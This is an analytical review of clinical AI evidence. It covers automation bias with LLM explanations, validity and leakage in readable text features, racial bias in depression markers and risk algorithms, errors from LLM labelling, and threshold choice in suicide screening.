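Researchers first described automation bias, or over-reliance on automated suggestions, in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In one study the review describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

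*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Deferring is often sensible when the source is usually reliable. An explanation could reduce undue deference by giving people something to check, or increase it by giving them a reason to stop checking. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the second possibility the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. One senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". That is reasonable when the explanation comes from a colleague, but an LLM can produce a plausible explanation for almost any diagnosis.

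*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by asking 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in images. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that classified ten of them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to see only the AI's prediction and its confidence, or to see one of three explanations as well. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same people's judgements without AI.

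| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's explanations had the best overall result and did the most damage when the AI was wrong. Compared with showing only the prediction, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right for a share p of the images, the average effect of adding the explanation is:

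4.8 × p − 6.5 × (1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above about 0.58, assuming people's reliance doesn't change with the AI's accuracy. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy without helping anyone tell good advice from bad, which readers can't detect in a study that reports only the average.

The way the researchers produced the explanations helps explain the result. A separate image model made each prediction, and then GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote reasons for it. When the image model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V gave the mole's uneven shape as a reason. The mole was unusual, so the explanation seemed to fit. Post-hoc explanations in many other tools also start from the model's answer, so they too can make a wrong answer seem right.

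### Does medical training protect against bad explanations?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, identifying which of many possible skin diseases an image showed. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on these physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Accuracy rose least with the LLM's explanations, by 17.7 points, compared with about 26 points with the prediction alone, although the difference was not significant.

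Xu gives a plausible reason in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's reasons with what they know, whereas people without training use them to form an opinion.

The physicians may seem resistant to wrong advice partly because the task was so hard. Without AI, their first choice was correct for only 11.5% of the images, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Xu and colleagues offer some better evidence that expertise helps, since medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations also helped physicians judge their own reliability, bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy than it was without AI.

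Trials with written cases are closer to how language models are used in clinics. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

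The planted errors included false evidence. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case in which a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and a blood test that pointed to myasthenia gravis. The altered advice gave a diagnosis of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case description. A physician could have caught the error by checking the description for that test.

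Physicians who received only correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the others was about 23 points. The trial concludes that wrong advice harmed the physicians' reasoning through automation bias. The design doesn't fully support this, because there was no group without AI. Some of the gap may have arisen because correct advice raised scores. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the problem.

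*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also used text, the admission records of patients with rare blood diseases. An LLM's lists of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the model's chain of thought did not restore it. This counts against the senior nurse's view that junior staff need explanations most, because they have the most to gain from correct advice but are also less able to recognise a bad argument.

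### Studies in which explanations helped

The best evidence that written explanations help comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis.

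Spitzer and colleagues think that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists detect errors, but the results support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 63% to 80% with the list. Those who saw the single diagnosis followed wrong advice no more often than those who saw the reasoning, in 25% to 31% of cases. Radiologists were about as likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the step-by-step reasoning behind it was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%), so they may not have checked the reasoning very closely.

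Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the single diagnosis remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for correctness, but not when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this second analysis leaves out cases where the advice made a larger difference. The study is good evidence for asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improves judgement.

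The radiologists were more accurate with some kinds of advice than with others, but they found all of them about equally helpful. Asking which kind they preferred would therefore not have identified the best one.

Other positive results have similar gaps. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so greater trust could only help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not significant.

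### The cost of ignoring correct advice

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans without AI, with its predictions, and with predictions plus marks on the scan. The AI was right for 80% of the scans. Clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring its correct advice than by following its wrong advice.

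This result depends partly on how often the AI was right. In 100 scans, clinicians had 80 chances to ignore correct advice and only 20 to follow wrong advice. Ignoring a tenth of the correct advice would lead to eight errors, and following a third of the wrong advice would lead to about seven, even though the clinicians were much worse at dealing with wrong advice. With a less accurate AI, following wrong advice could easily become the larger problem. A count of errors also doesn't reflect the different consequences of missing a bleed and reporting one that isn't there.

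When the AI was right, its marked scans raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI. That increase combines the effects of the prediction and the marks. Clinicians also rated the marked scans as more useful than plain predictions. Marks on a scan are easier to check than a general explanation, because a clinician can look at the marked spot and judge whether there is blood. Linking a text score to a passage in an interview allows a similar check.

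### Warning people when to doubt the advice

Clinicians may benefit more from knowing when advice is likely to be wrong than from reading the reasons for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested accuracy cues with 72 physicians trained in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating supplied by three LLMs from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

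The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The ratings may also work less well in practice. Other LLMs can probably detect an error planted by a researcher, but they may share the errors ChatGPT makes on its own, since Bolla and colleagues found that different models often give the same answers.

Clinics can also choose when people see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, because seeing it first tended to make people more deferential. Among physicians, deference increased most with the LLM's explanations. Yet the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Both findings make sense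 if people who have already decided pay less attention to all advice, good or bad. If so, asking clinicians for their own diagnosis first is safer when the tool is often wrong, but may cause them to miss correct diagnoses from a very accurate tool.

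## Do readable features measure what their names say?

Readable features often only partly measure what their names suggest. A feature may be named "hopelessness", but researchers have to test whether it measures that. Its value may reflect something else in the text, or it may mean different things for different groups of people. In one US study, use of the word "I" rose with depression in White people's Facebook posts but not in Black people's. In social science, fairly small errors in such features can produce false findings.

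### Consistent scores and valid scores

Psychologists expect a questionnaire to pass several kinds of test before anyone relies on its scores. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues argue that text tools usually get only one, a check of whether the tool reproduces labels that people assigned. They call this a double standard because researchers would never publish a questionnaire on so little evidence.

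A score is reliable if it stays consistent when nothing relevant has changed. A developer can test this by scoring the same people's writing a few days apart, or by rewording the prompt. Low and colleagues cite a model for detecting paranoia that gave people similar scores over several days. Lin's depression raters did much worse when only the order of the answer letters changed. A word count always gives the same result for the same text, but it can still be an unreliable measure of the person, who may write about a holiday one day and a funeral the next.

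A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is named after. Researchers cannot observe hopelessness directly, for example, so they compare a hopelessness score with other measures. It should correlate strongly with a hopelessness questionnaire (convergent validity) and more weakly with questionnaires about anger or pain (discriminant validity). If all these correlations were 0.6, the score would probably be measuring general distress. A study that reported only the correlation with the hopelessness questionnaire would not reveal this. Lee and colleagues' sleep score passes the convergent test. To pass the discriminant test, it would have to correlate less with people's answers about appetite and tiredness than with their answers about sleep.

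Two bad measures can correlate with each other, so a correlation cannot prove that a measure is valid. Low and colleagues describe a stronger test for a score of momentary anxiety. Researchers would randomly assign people to a relaxing or a stressful task and have them write about their feelings immediately afterwards. A valid score should be lower after the relaxing task. This test works only for attributes that researchers can ethically change. They could not, for example, make patients hopeless.

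In their own experiments, Low and colleagues tested content validity, which for a text tool means recognising the different ways people express a problem. They used conversations from Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, whose counsellors had labelled each conversation by issue, such as self-harm or bullying. For each of 13 issues, each method had to distinguish conversations about that issue from conversations about others. They then tested the methods on words and phrases that clinicians had rated as obvious signs of an issue, such as "anorexia" for eating problems.

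| Method | AUC on conversations | Obvious phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC word counts, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% |
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% |
| Gemma 7B, a small LLM | 0.82 | 91% |

One of these methods misses half of the obvious phrases, which its AUC does not reflect. A rare word hardly affects average accuracy, but missing it could matter a great deal to the patient who uses it. The researchers built the method that scored 100% from the same phrases they tested it on, so its result is less impressive than it looks. A tool that flagged every text would also score 100%, so the phrase test is useful only alongside a measure of false alarms.

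Even a valid feature can lead to a wrong conclusion. In a second experiment, Low and colleagues used readable scores for 49 known risk factors to predict which conversations with suicidal people ended with a request for emergency services. Mentions of lethal means were by far the strongest predictor, and the researchers suggest that such rankings can inform theories of suicide risk. But means ranked so high partly because the researchers had chosen a comparison group of people who had suicidal thoughts but no plans, means or time frame.

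### A readable name on an opaque score

Lin and Morency concede that a language model's biases may carry over into the scores it computes for SenteCon. Suppose a model that scores hopelessness learned from text that often mentions unemployment alongside despair. It might then give "I lost my job in March" a high score even if the writer is optimistic. The final formula would include a weight for hopelessness but none for employment, so someone checking it for bias could easily conclude that employment played no part. Fine-tuning can make scores match their names even less well, as it did for SenteCon.

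Telling an LLM to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge from the DAIC-WOZ interviews whether people were depressed. One version of the prompt told it to treat people equally whatever their race, gender or other protected characteristics. The instruction seemed to reduce the gender gap when the prompt included one example interview, but it did not effectively reduce the racial gaps. The evidence on race is limited because the collection has only nine depressed African American participants and three depressed Hispanic participants, so missing one of those three lowers the detection rate for Hispanic participants by 33 percentage points.

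### How a concept score can carry other information

In a concept bottleneck, a score can carry information beyond its concept, and the final formula can use that information. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a tool predicts depression from a single concept, poor sleep, scored from 0 to 1. Here are four invented patients:

| Patient | Sleeps badly | Feels hopeless | Depressed | Sleep score |
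|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | 0.1 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

If a score above 0.5 means poor sleep, the tool classifies everyone's sleep correctly. A formula that used only the true yes-or-no answers could not tell A from B, so it would get at most three of the four diagnoses right. A cut-off of 0.2 on the scores gets all four right, because B's hopelessness has raised B's sleep score. A clinician would read that the tool flagged B for poor sleep, although B sleeps well. If the clinician corrected B's score to 0, the tool would stop flagging B, even though B would still be hopeless and depressed.

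Leakage is easy to understand when developers train the concept scores and the final prediction together, since extra information in the scores improves the prediction. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that it also happens when developers train the two parts separately. The researchers trained a network on images of handwritten digits to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then had to predict from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always "no". The prediction should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which helped to identify the digit.

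The same researchers also made an artificial dataset in which the answer depended on three concepts, and gave the model only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. Using the model's own scores for them instead gave an AUC of 0.999, because the scores also contained information about the missing concept. Adding an extra, unnamed feature to hold that information did not stop the leakage.

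Leakage does not lower accuracy, so it is hard to notice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helps it predict "male". Mahinpei and colleagues used digit images and artificial data in their experiments, which therefore can't show how common leakage is in clinical text tools. But any text score with intermediate values could carry extra information in the same way.

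Developers who have trusted labels for the concepts can measure leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating concept bottlenecks, uses a formula that amounts to:

leakage = (information in the score − information in the true concept) / uncertainty about the answer

"Information" here means how much knowing the score or the concept reduces uncertainty about the answer. In the example above, knowing whether a patient sleeps badly removes about 38% of the uncertainty about depression, while the sleep score removes all of it. The leakage is the difference, 0.62; a negative difference would count as zero. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) adds a similar measure of how much each concept score reveals about the other concepts.

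*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that is easier to interpret. Developers shuffle the concept labels among the training examples, so a patient who sleeps well may be labelled "sleeps badly", and then retrain the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. In the paper's tests on images, one existing design leaked strongly, while its new design showed no sign of leakage.

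*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be benign, provided that the model's predictions still improve when an expert corrects its concept scores. The paper points out that lists of concepts for real problems are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to the listed concepts may be too inaccurate to use. It proposes training models to remain accurate when an expert has supplied every concept. This is a sensible aim if people only want a good prediction that they can correct, but it does not help a therapist who takes the sleep score as a fact about the patient.

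### When the same word means different things in different groups

A score has measurement invariance if it means the same thing in different groups. Equally depressed people should then get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. A difference between the groups' averages does not disprove this, since one group may really be more depressed. Researchers therefore compare people at the same level of depression on a trusted measure, for example with a regression:

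score = a + b × depression + c × group + d × depression × group

"Group" is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. The score rises by b per point of depression in the first group and by b + d in the second. If d is not zero, the score tracks depression more closely in one group than in the other. If d is zero but c is not, one group gets higher scores at every level of depression.

Rai, Stade and colleagues used this kind of test in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024). They recruited US adults who completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts, then matched Black and White participants by age and gender. The final sample had 868 people, half of them Black, and a typical participant had written more than 12,000 words. They used LIWC to count "I", "me" and "my". Earlier studies had repeatedly linked these words to depression, and psychologists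 often take them as a sign that a person's attention is turned inwards.

The use of "I" rose with depression among White participants but not among Black participants, even though Black participants used "I" more overall and their use varied about as much. A clinic that flagged people for saying "I" a lot would therefore flag Black people more often without identifying which of them were depressed. Five of the 23 topics that expressed negative emotions showed a similar difference, including self-criticism and worthlessness.

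Rai and colleagues also trained models to predict the PHQ-9 score from a large set of word counts and topics. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black participants' own language did not help. Embeddings from BERT, an older language model, showed the same pattern with lower correlations throughout. Even the best correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in depression scores, which is too little to support a decision about one person. For Black participants, the figure is under 2%.

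Two published replies question what can be concluded from these results about language in general. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, notes that Facebook posts are public, and that Black people who expect prejudice may talk about depression only in private. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, asks why the model trained on Black participants did better on White ones, when models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on. Perhaps some markers exist in both groups but are weaker in Black participants' posts. Wang also wants stronger models tested before anyone concludes that depression may not show in Black people's language. Rai and colleagues had suggested that only as one possibility; another was that it shows in markers they did not examine, such as tone of voice. Rai told Penn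 Medicine that models might need more data from Black people. Under any of these explanations, a clinic that used these models on such posts would get much worse estimates for its Black patients.

The comparison also assumes that the PHQ-9 works equally well in both groups, and Rai and colleagues cite two studies that support this. But not every depression measure works equally well across groups. *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* used data from the UK Biobank health study to study people with a history of depression. The CIDI-SF, a standard set of interview questions, was less likely to detect depression in Black and Asian participants than in White ones.

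Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Rai and colleagues' study. Later work suggests that the meaning of "I" depends on the topic and perhaps the language, so a count of "I" alone doesn't tell a clinician much, even though it is one of the easiest features to read. For *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) randomly assigned 457 US students to write about a very sad or a very happy memory. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" slightly more in the sad memories (a correlation of 0.15) but not in the happy ones (−0.05). *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found more use of "I" in negative memories. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*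 (Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues, 2026) found no link between "I" and symptoms among 445 Turkish adolescents, even though the study counted the word endings that express "I" and "my" in Turkish. Words for negative emotions were linked to the adolescents' symptoms.

### How labelling errors create false findings

Social scientists often use labels to compare groups, and labelling errors that differ between the groups can look like a real difference. Suppose a researcher has an LLM label 1,000 posts from each of two towns as hopeless or not. In truth, 20% of the posts from each town are hopeless.

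| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeless posts | 200 | 200 |
| Hopeless posts that the LLM recognises | 180 | 120 |
| Other posts that it wrongly labels hopeless | 40 | 40 |
| Total labelled hopeless | 220 (22%) | 160 (16%) |

The LLM classifies 91% of the posts correctly, which most researchers would consider good. But a standard test would find the six-point difference highly significant (p < 0.001), even though it exists only because people in town B express hopelessness in ways the LLM tends to miss. Collecting more posts would make the false result look more certain.

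Errors that are equally common in both towns instead make a real difference between them look smaller. If the LLM recognised 75% of hopeless posts in each town and wrongly labelled 5% of the others as hopeless, a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 7, and the researcher might miss it.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 LLMs repeat them with varied prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and checked whether the statistical conclusions were correct. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the strongest models and for half with small ones. Missing a real effect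 was more common than finding a false one.

The error rate approached 70% when the p-value was close to the usual limit of 0.05, where a slight change in the labels is enough to reverse the conclusion. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. Better models made fewer errors, so current ones may do better than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. However, Baumann and colleagues found that even highly accurate models still carried this risk, which the example of the two towns helps to explain.

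The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. Refining a prompt until the labels agree with human ones, as Pew does, is therefore worthwhile but does not guarantee a correct conclusion. Pew would also need to check whether the remaining errors differ between the groups it compares. A dishonest researcher could still exploit prompt wording to get a desired result. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed by choosing among the models and a handful of prompts. They recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

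Researchers can correct the estimates by having people label a random sample of the same texts:

corrected share = LLM's share in all posts + average of (human label − LLM label) in the sample

A label of 1 means hopeless and 0 means not hopeless. In town A, the LLM's share is 2 points too high, so the correction brings 22% down to about 20%. In town B, it is 4 points too low, so 16% rises to about 20%, and the false difference disappears. The sample has to be random, because a sample of easy posts would hide the errors. The correction can't remove errors that the human labellers share.

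Correcting for the LLM's errors makes the estimate less precise. With 100 human labels from each town, the margin of error for the difference grows from about 3 points to about 9, so the researcher would often miss a true difference of 6 points. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off among the 21 approaches they tested. Correction methods brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no LLM labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for mixing human and LLM labels without correction. Even with 1,000 human labels, about a fifth of the conclusions were wrong, presumably because the sample was still too small to detect weak effects.

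This remedy is of little use to a clinic that makes decisions about individual patients, because it corrects an average without identifying which patients are mislabeled.

### Which tests does a named score need?

The answer depends on how people use the score. A sleep score that partly reflects hopelessness may do little harm if a clinic uses only the total depression estimate. But if a therapist offers insomnia treatment because of the sleep score, the therapist needs separate evidence that it measures sleep problems.

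| Test | What it requires | A result that counts against the name |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Two texts from the same people a few days apart, and several wordings of the prompt | Scores change although the people have not |
| Construct validity | Questionnaires on the named attribute and on similar ones | "Sleep" correlates as strongly with appetite as with sleep |
| Content validity | Phrases that clinicians consider obvious, and texts without the attribute | The tool misses common expressions or flags nearly everything |
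| Leakage, if a trained formula uses the scores | Retraining with shuffled concept labels | The model still predicts better than chance |
| Measurement invariance | A trusted measure for enough people in each group | The score tracks the attribute in one group only |

A clinic could run the phrase test in an afternoon, but only the developer can retrain the model. Testing for invariance requires the most participants. A study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between correlations of 0.39 and 0.13, and many more to detect a smaller gap. Few clinics could do this alone, so the vendor would have to run the study or several clinics would have to pool their data. Until someone has done this for the groups a clinic serves, a questionnaire already tested in those groups is the safer choice.

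## Why can a model that is fully understood still lead to an unjustified decision?

A readable formula shows how a model turns facts about a person into a score. Even if every feature is readable and measures what its name says, the clinic must still show separately that the score predicts the right thing, that the cut-off is sensible, that the resulting action helps, and that scoring the person was justified at all. The best-documented failures involve structured patient data, but a tool that scores interviews or messages raises the same problems.

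### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to help choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial program at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

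The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted their medical costs for the next year. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need because sicker patients usually cost more and insurers already have the figures. The predictions were also about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

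But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination as possible reasons. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Giving equally sick patients equal priority would have raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

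An inspector who read the formula would probably have been reassured, because the developers had left race out. Its weights could all have been right for predicting cost, but the developers were mistaken to use cost as a measure of need. To measure how much this choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models the same way, again without race, and changed only the target.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
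|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The hospital has to choose what the model predicts, because the right target depends on the programme's purpose. A programme meant to save money might reasonably predict avoidable costs, while one meant to treat the sickest patients should predict illness.

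The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from each score band would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

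Text tools also learn from proxies, such as past referrals in place of patients' actual need for care. A model trained on referrals learns clinicians' past referral patterns, including any tendency to overlook certain patients. It would reproduce that tendency even if its features were as readable as "poor sleep" and "hopelessness".

### Faults in plain sight

Anyone could read the race term in the 2009 kidney equation, which multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. The term reflected an average difference in the data behind the equation, but that difference did not settle whether doctors should apply the term to individual patients. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose other values gave 18 got an estimate of 20.9 and did not yet qualify. Critics could name the exact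 term they objected to, but the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology did not recommend an equation without race until 2021.

REACH VET, a suicide-risk model used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is a similar case. Researchers used machine learning to reduce 381 variables from health records to 61, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. Since 2017, the VA has run the model every month and notified staff about the patients in the top 0.1% of risk at each facility. Clinicians then review these patients' care and try to contact them.

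The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reports what the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, found when it investigated the model using documents that listed the variables. The model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. It also favoured White men, and it left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, though both are linked to suicide among female veterans. The VA replied that it had considered sexual trauma but that other variables predicted suicide better.

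The VA may have been right about that and still have made a poor choice. Women were only about 9% of its patients, so a factor that matters mainly for women adds little to overall accuracy. Choosing variables by their average contribution therefore puts smaller groups at a disadvantage. Whether the VA should accept slightly lower overall accuracy to find more women at risk is a question about fairness that cannot be answered by reading the model's weights.

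The criticism had an effect. Nextgov/FCW (2024) reported on a bill from Senator Jon Tester that would have required the VA to include risk factors weighted for women. The VA began using a new version of the model in June 2025. It includes sexual trauma and partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes 650 predictors and ensemble methods, which combine several models, and reports better identification of cases and equitable performance across demographic groups. The new version is probably harder to interpret than the one it replaced, but if the reported results hold, it is also fairer.

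### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a health service uses a text tool to screen 100,000 people, 500 of whom will attempt suicide in the next year. The tool flags 60% of the people who will make an attempt (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 4,975 | 5,275 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,525 | 94,725 |
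| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 300 of the 5,275 people flagged, or 5.7%, will attempt suicide. This can happen even if the features are valid, because attempts are rare and a small error rate among the 99,500 people who will not attempt suicide produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The tool classifies 94.8% of people correctly, which is less than the 99.5% achieved by never flagging anyone. For half of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.7%.

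Whether 5.7% is high enough to act on depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a person will attempt suicide if nobody intervenes. Let B be the benefit of intervening for someone who would otherwise make an attempt, and H the harm of intervening for someone who would not. On average, acting does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, so the rule is to act when:

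p > H / (H + B)

Suppose the service plans a supportive phone call, and assume for now that the call always prevents the attempt. If that benefit is worth 99 times the harm of an unnecessary call, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Compulsory admission to hospital does much more harm to someone who was never in danger. If the benefit is only four times that harm, the threshold is 20%. A person with a probability of 5.7% should then get the call but not the admission. The service should also use each person's own probability, because 5.7% is an average and the probability is lower for people just above the cut-off.

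A perfect explanation of the score might show that a person's estimate was high because of hopelessness and a recent discharge from hospital. It would not show how much harm an unnecessary admission does or how much benefit there is in preventing a suicide attempt. Research can measure how often unnecessary admissions cost people their jobs or put them off seeking help. Weighing those harms against the benefit of preventing an attempt is a value judgement, on which patients and psychiatrists may well disagree.

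Developers can weigh benefit against harm without noticing when they use a standard statistical method to choose a cut-off. They often choose the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. If the tool's probabilities are accurate, this means flagging everyone whose risk is above the group's average. With an average risk of 0.5%, this choice implies that the benefit of a correct flag is 199 times the harm of a false one. With an average risk of 20%, as there might be for depression in some clinics, the implied benefit is only four times the harm.

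Published results for suicide prediction are in some ways less favourable than the invented ones. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* reports that patients in REACH VET's top 0.1% died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate for VA patients. This group therefore accounts for only 3% of all the suicides (30 times 0.1%). Each flagged person's probability of suicide is also low, at about 1.1% a year. The VA treats about 6 million patients a year, and *Using natural language processing to develop risk-tier specific suicide prediction models* (2024) counted 4,584 suicides among its patients in 2017 and 2018. The overall rate is therefore about 38 per 100,000 a year, which is multiplied by 30 to get the 1.1%.

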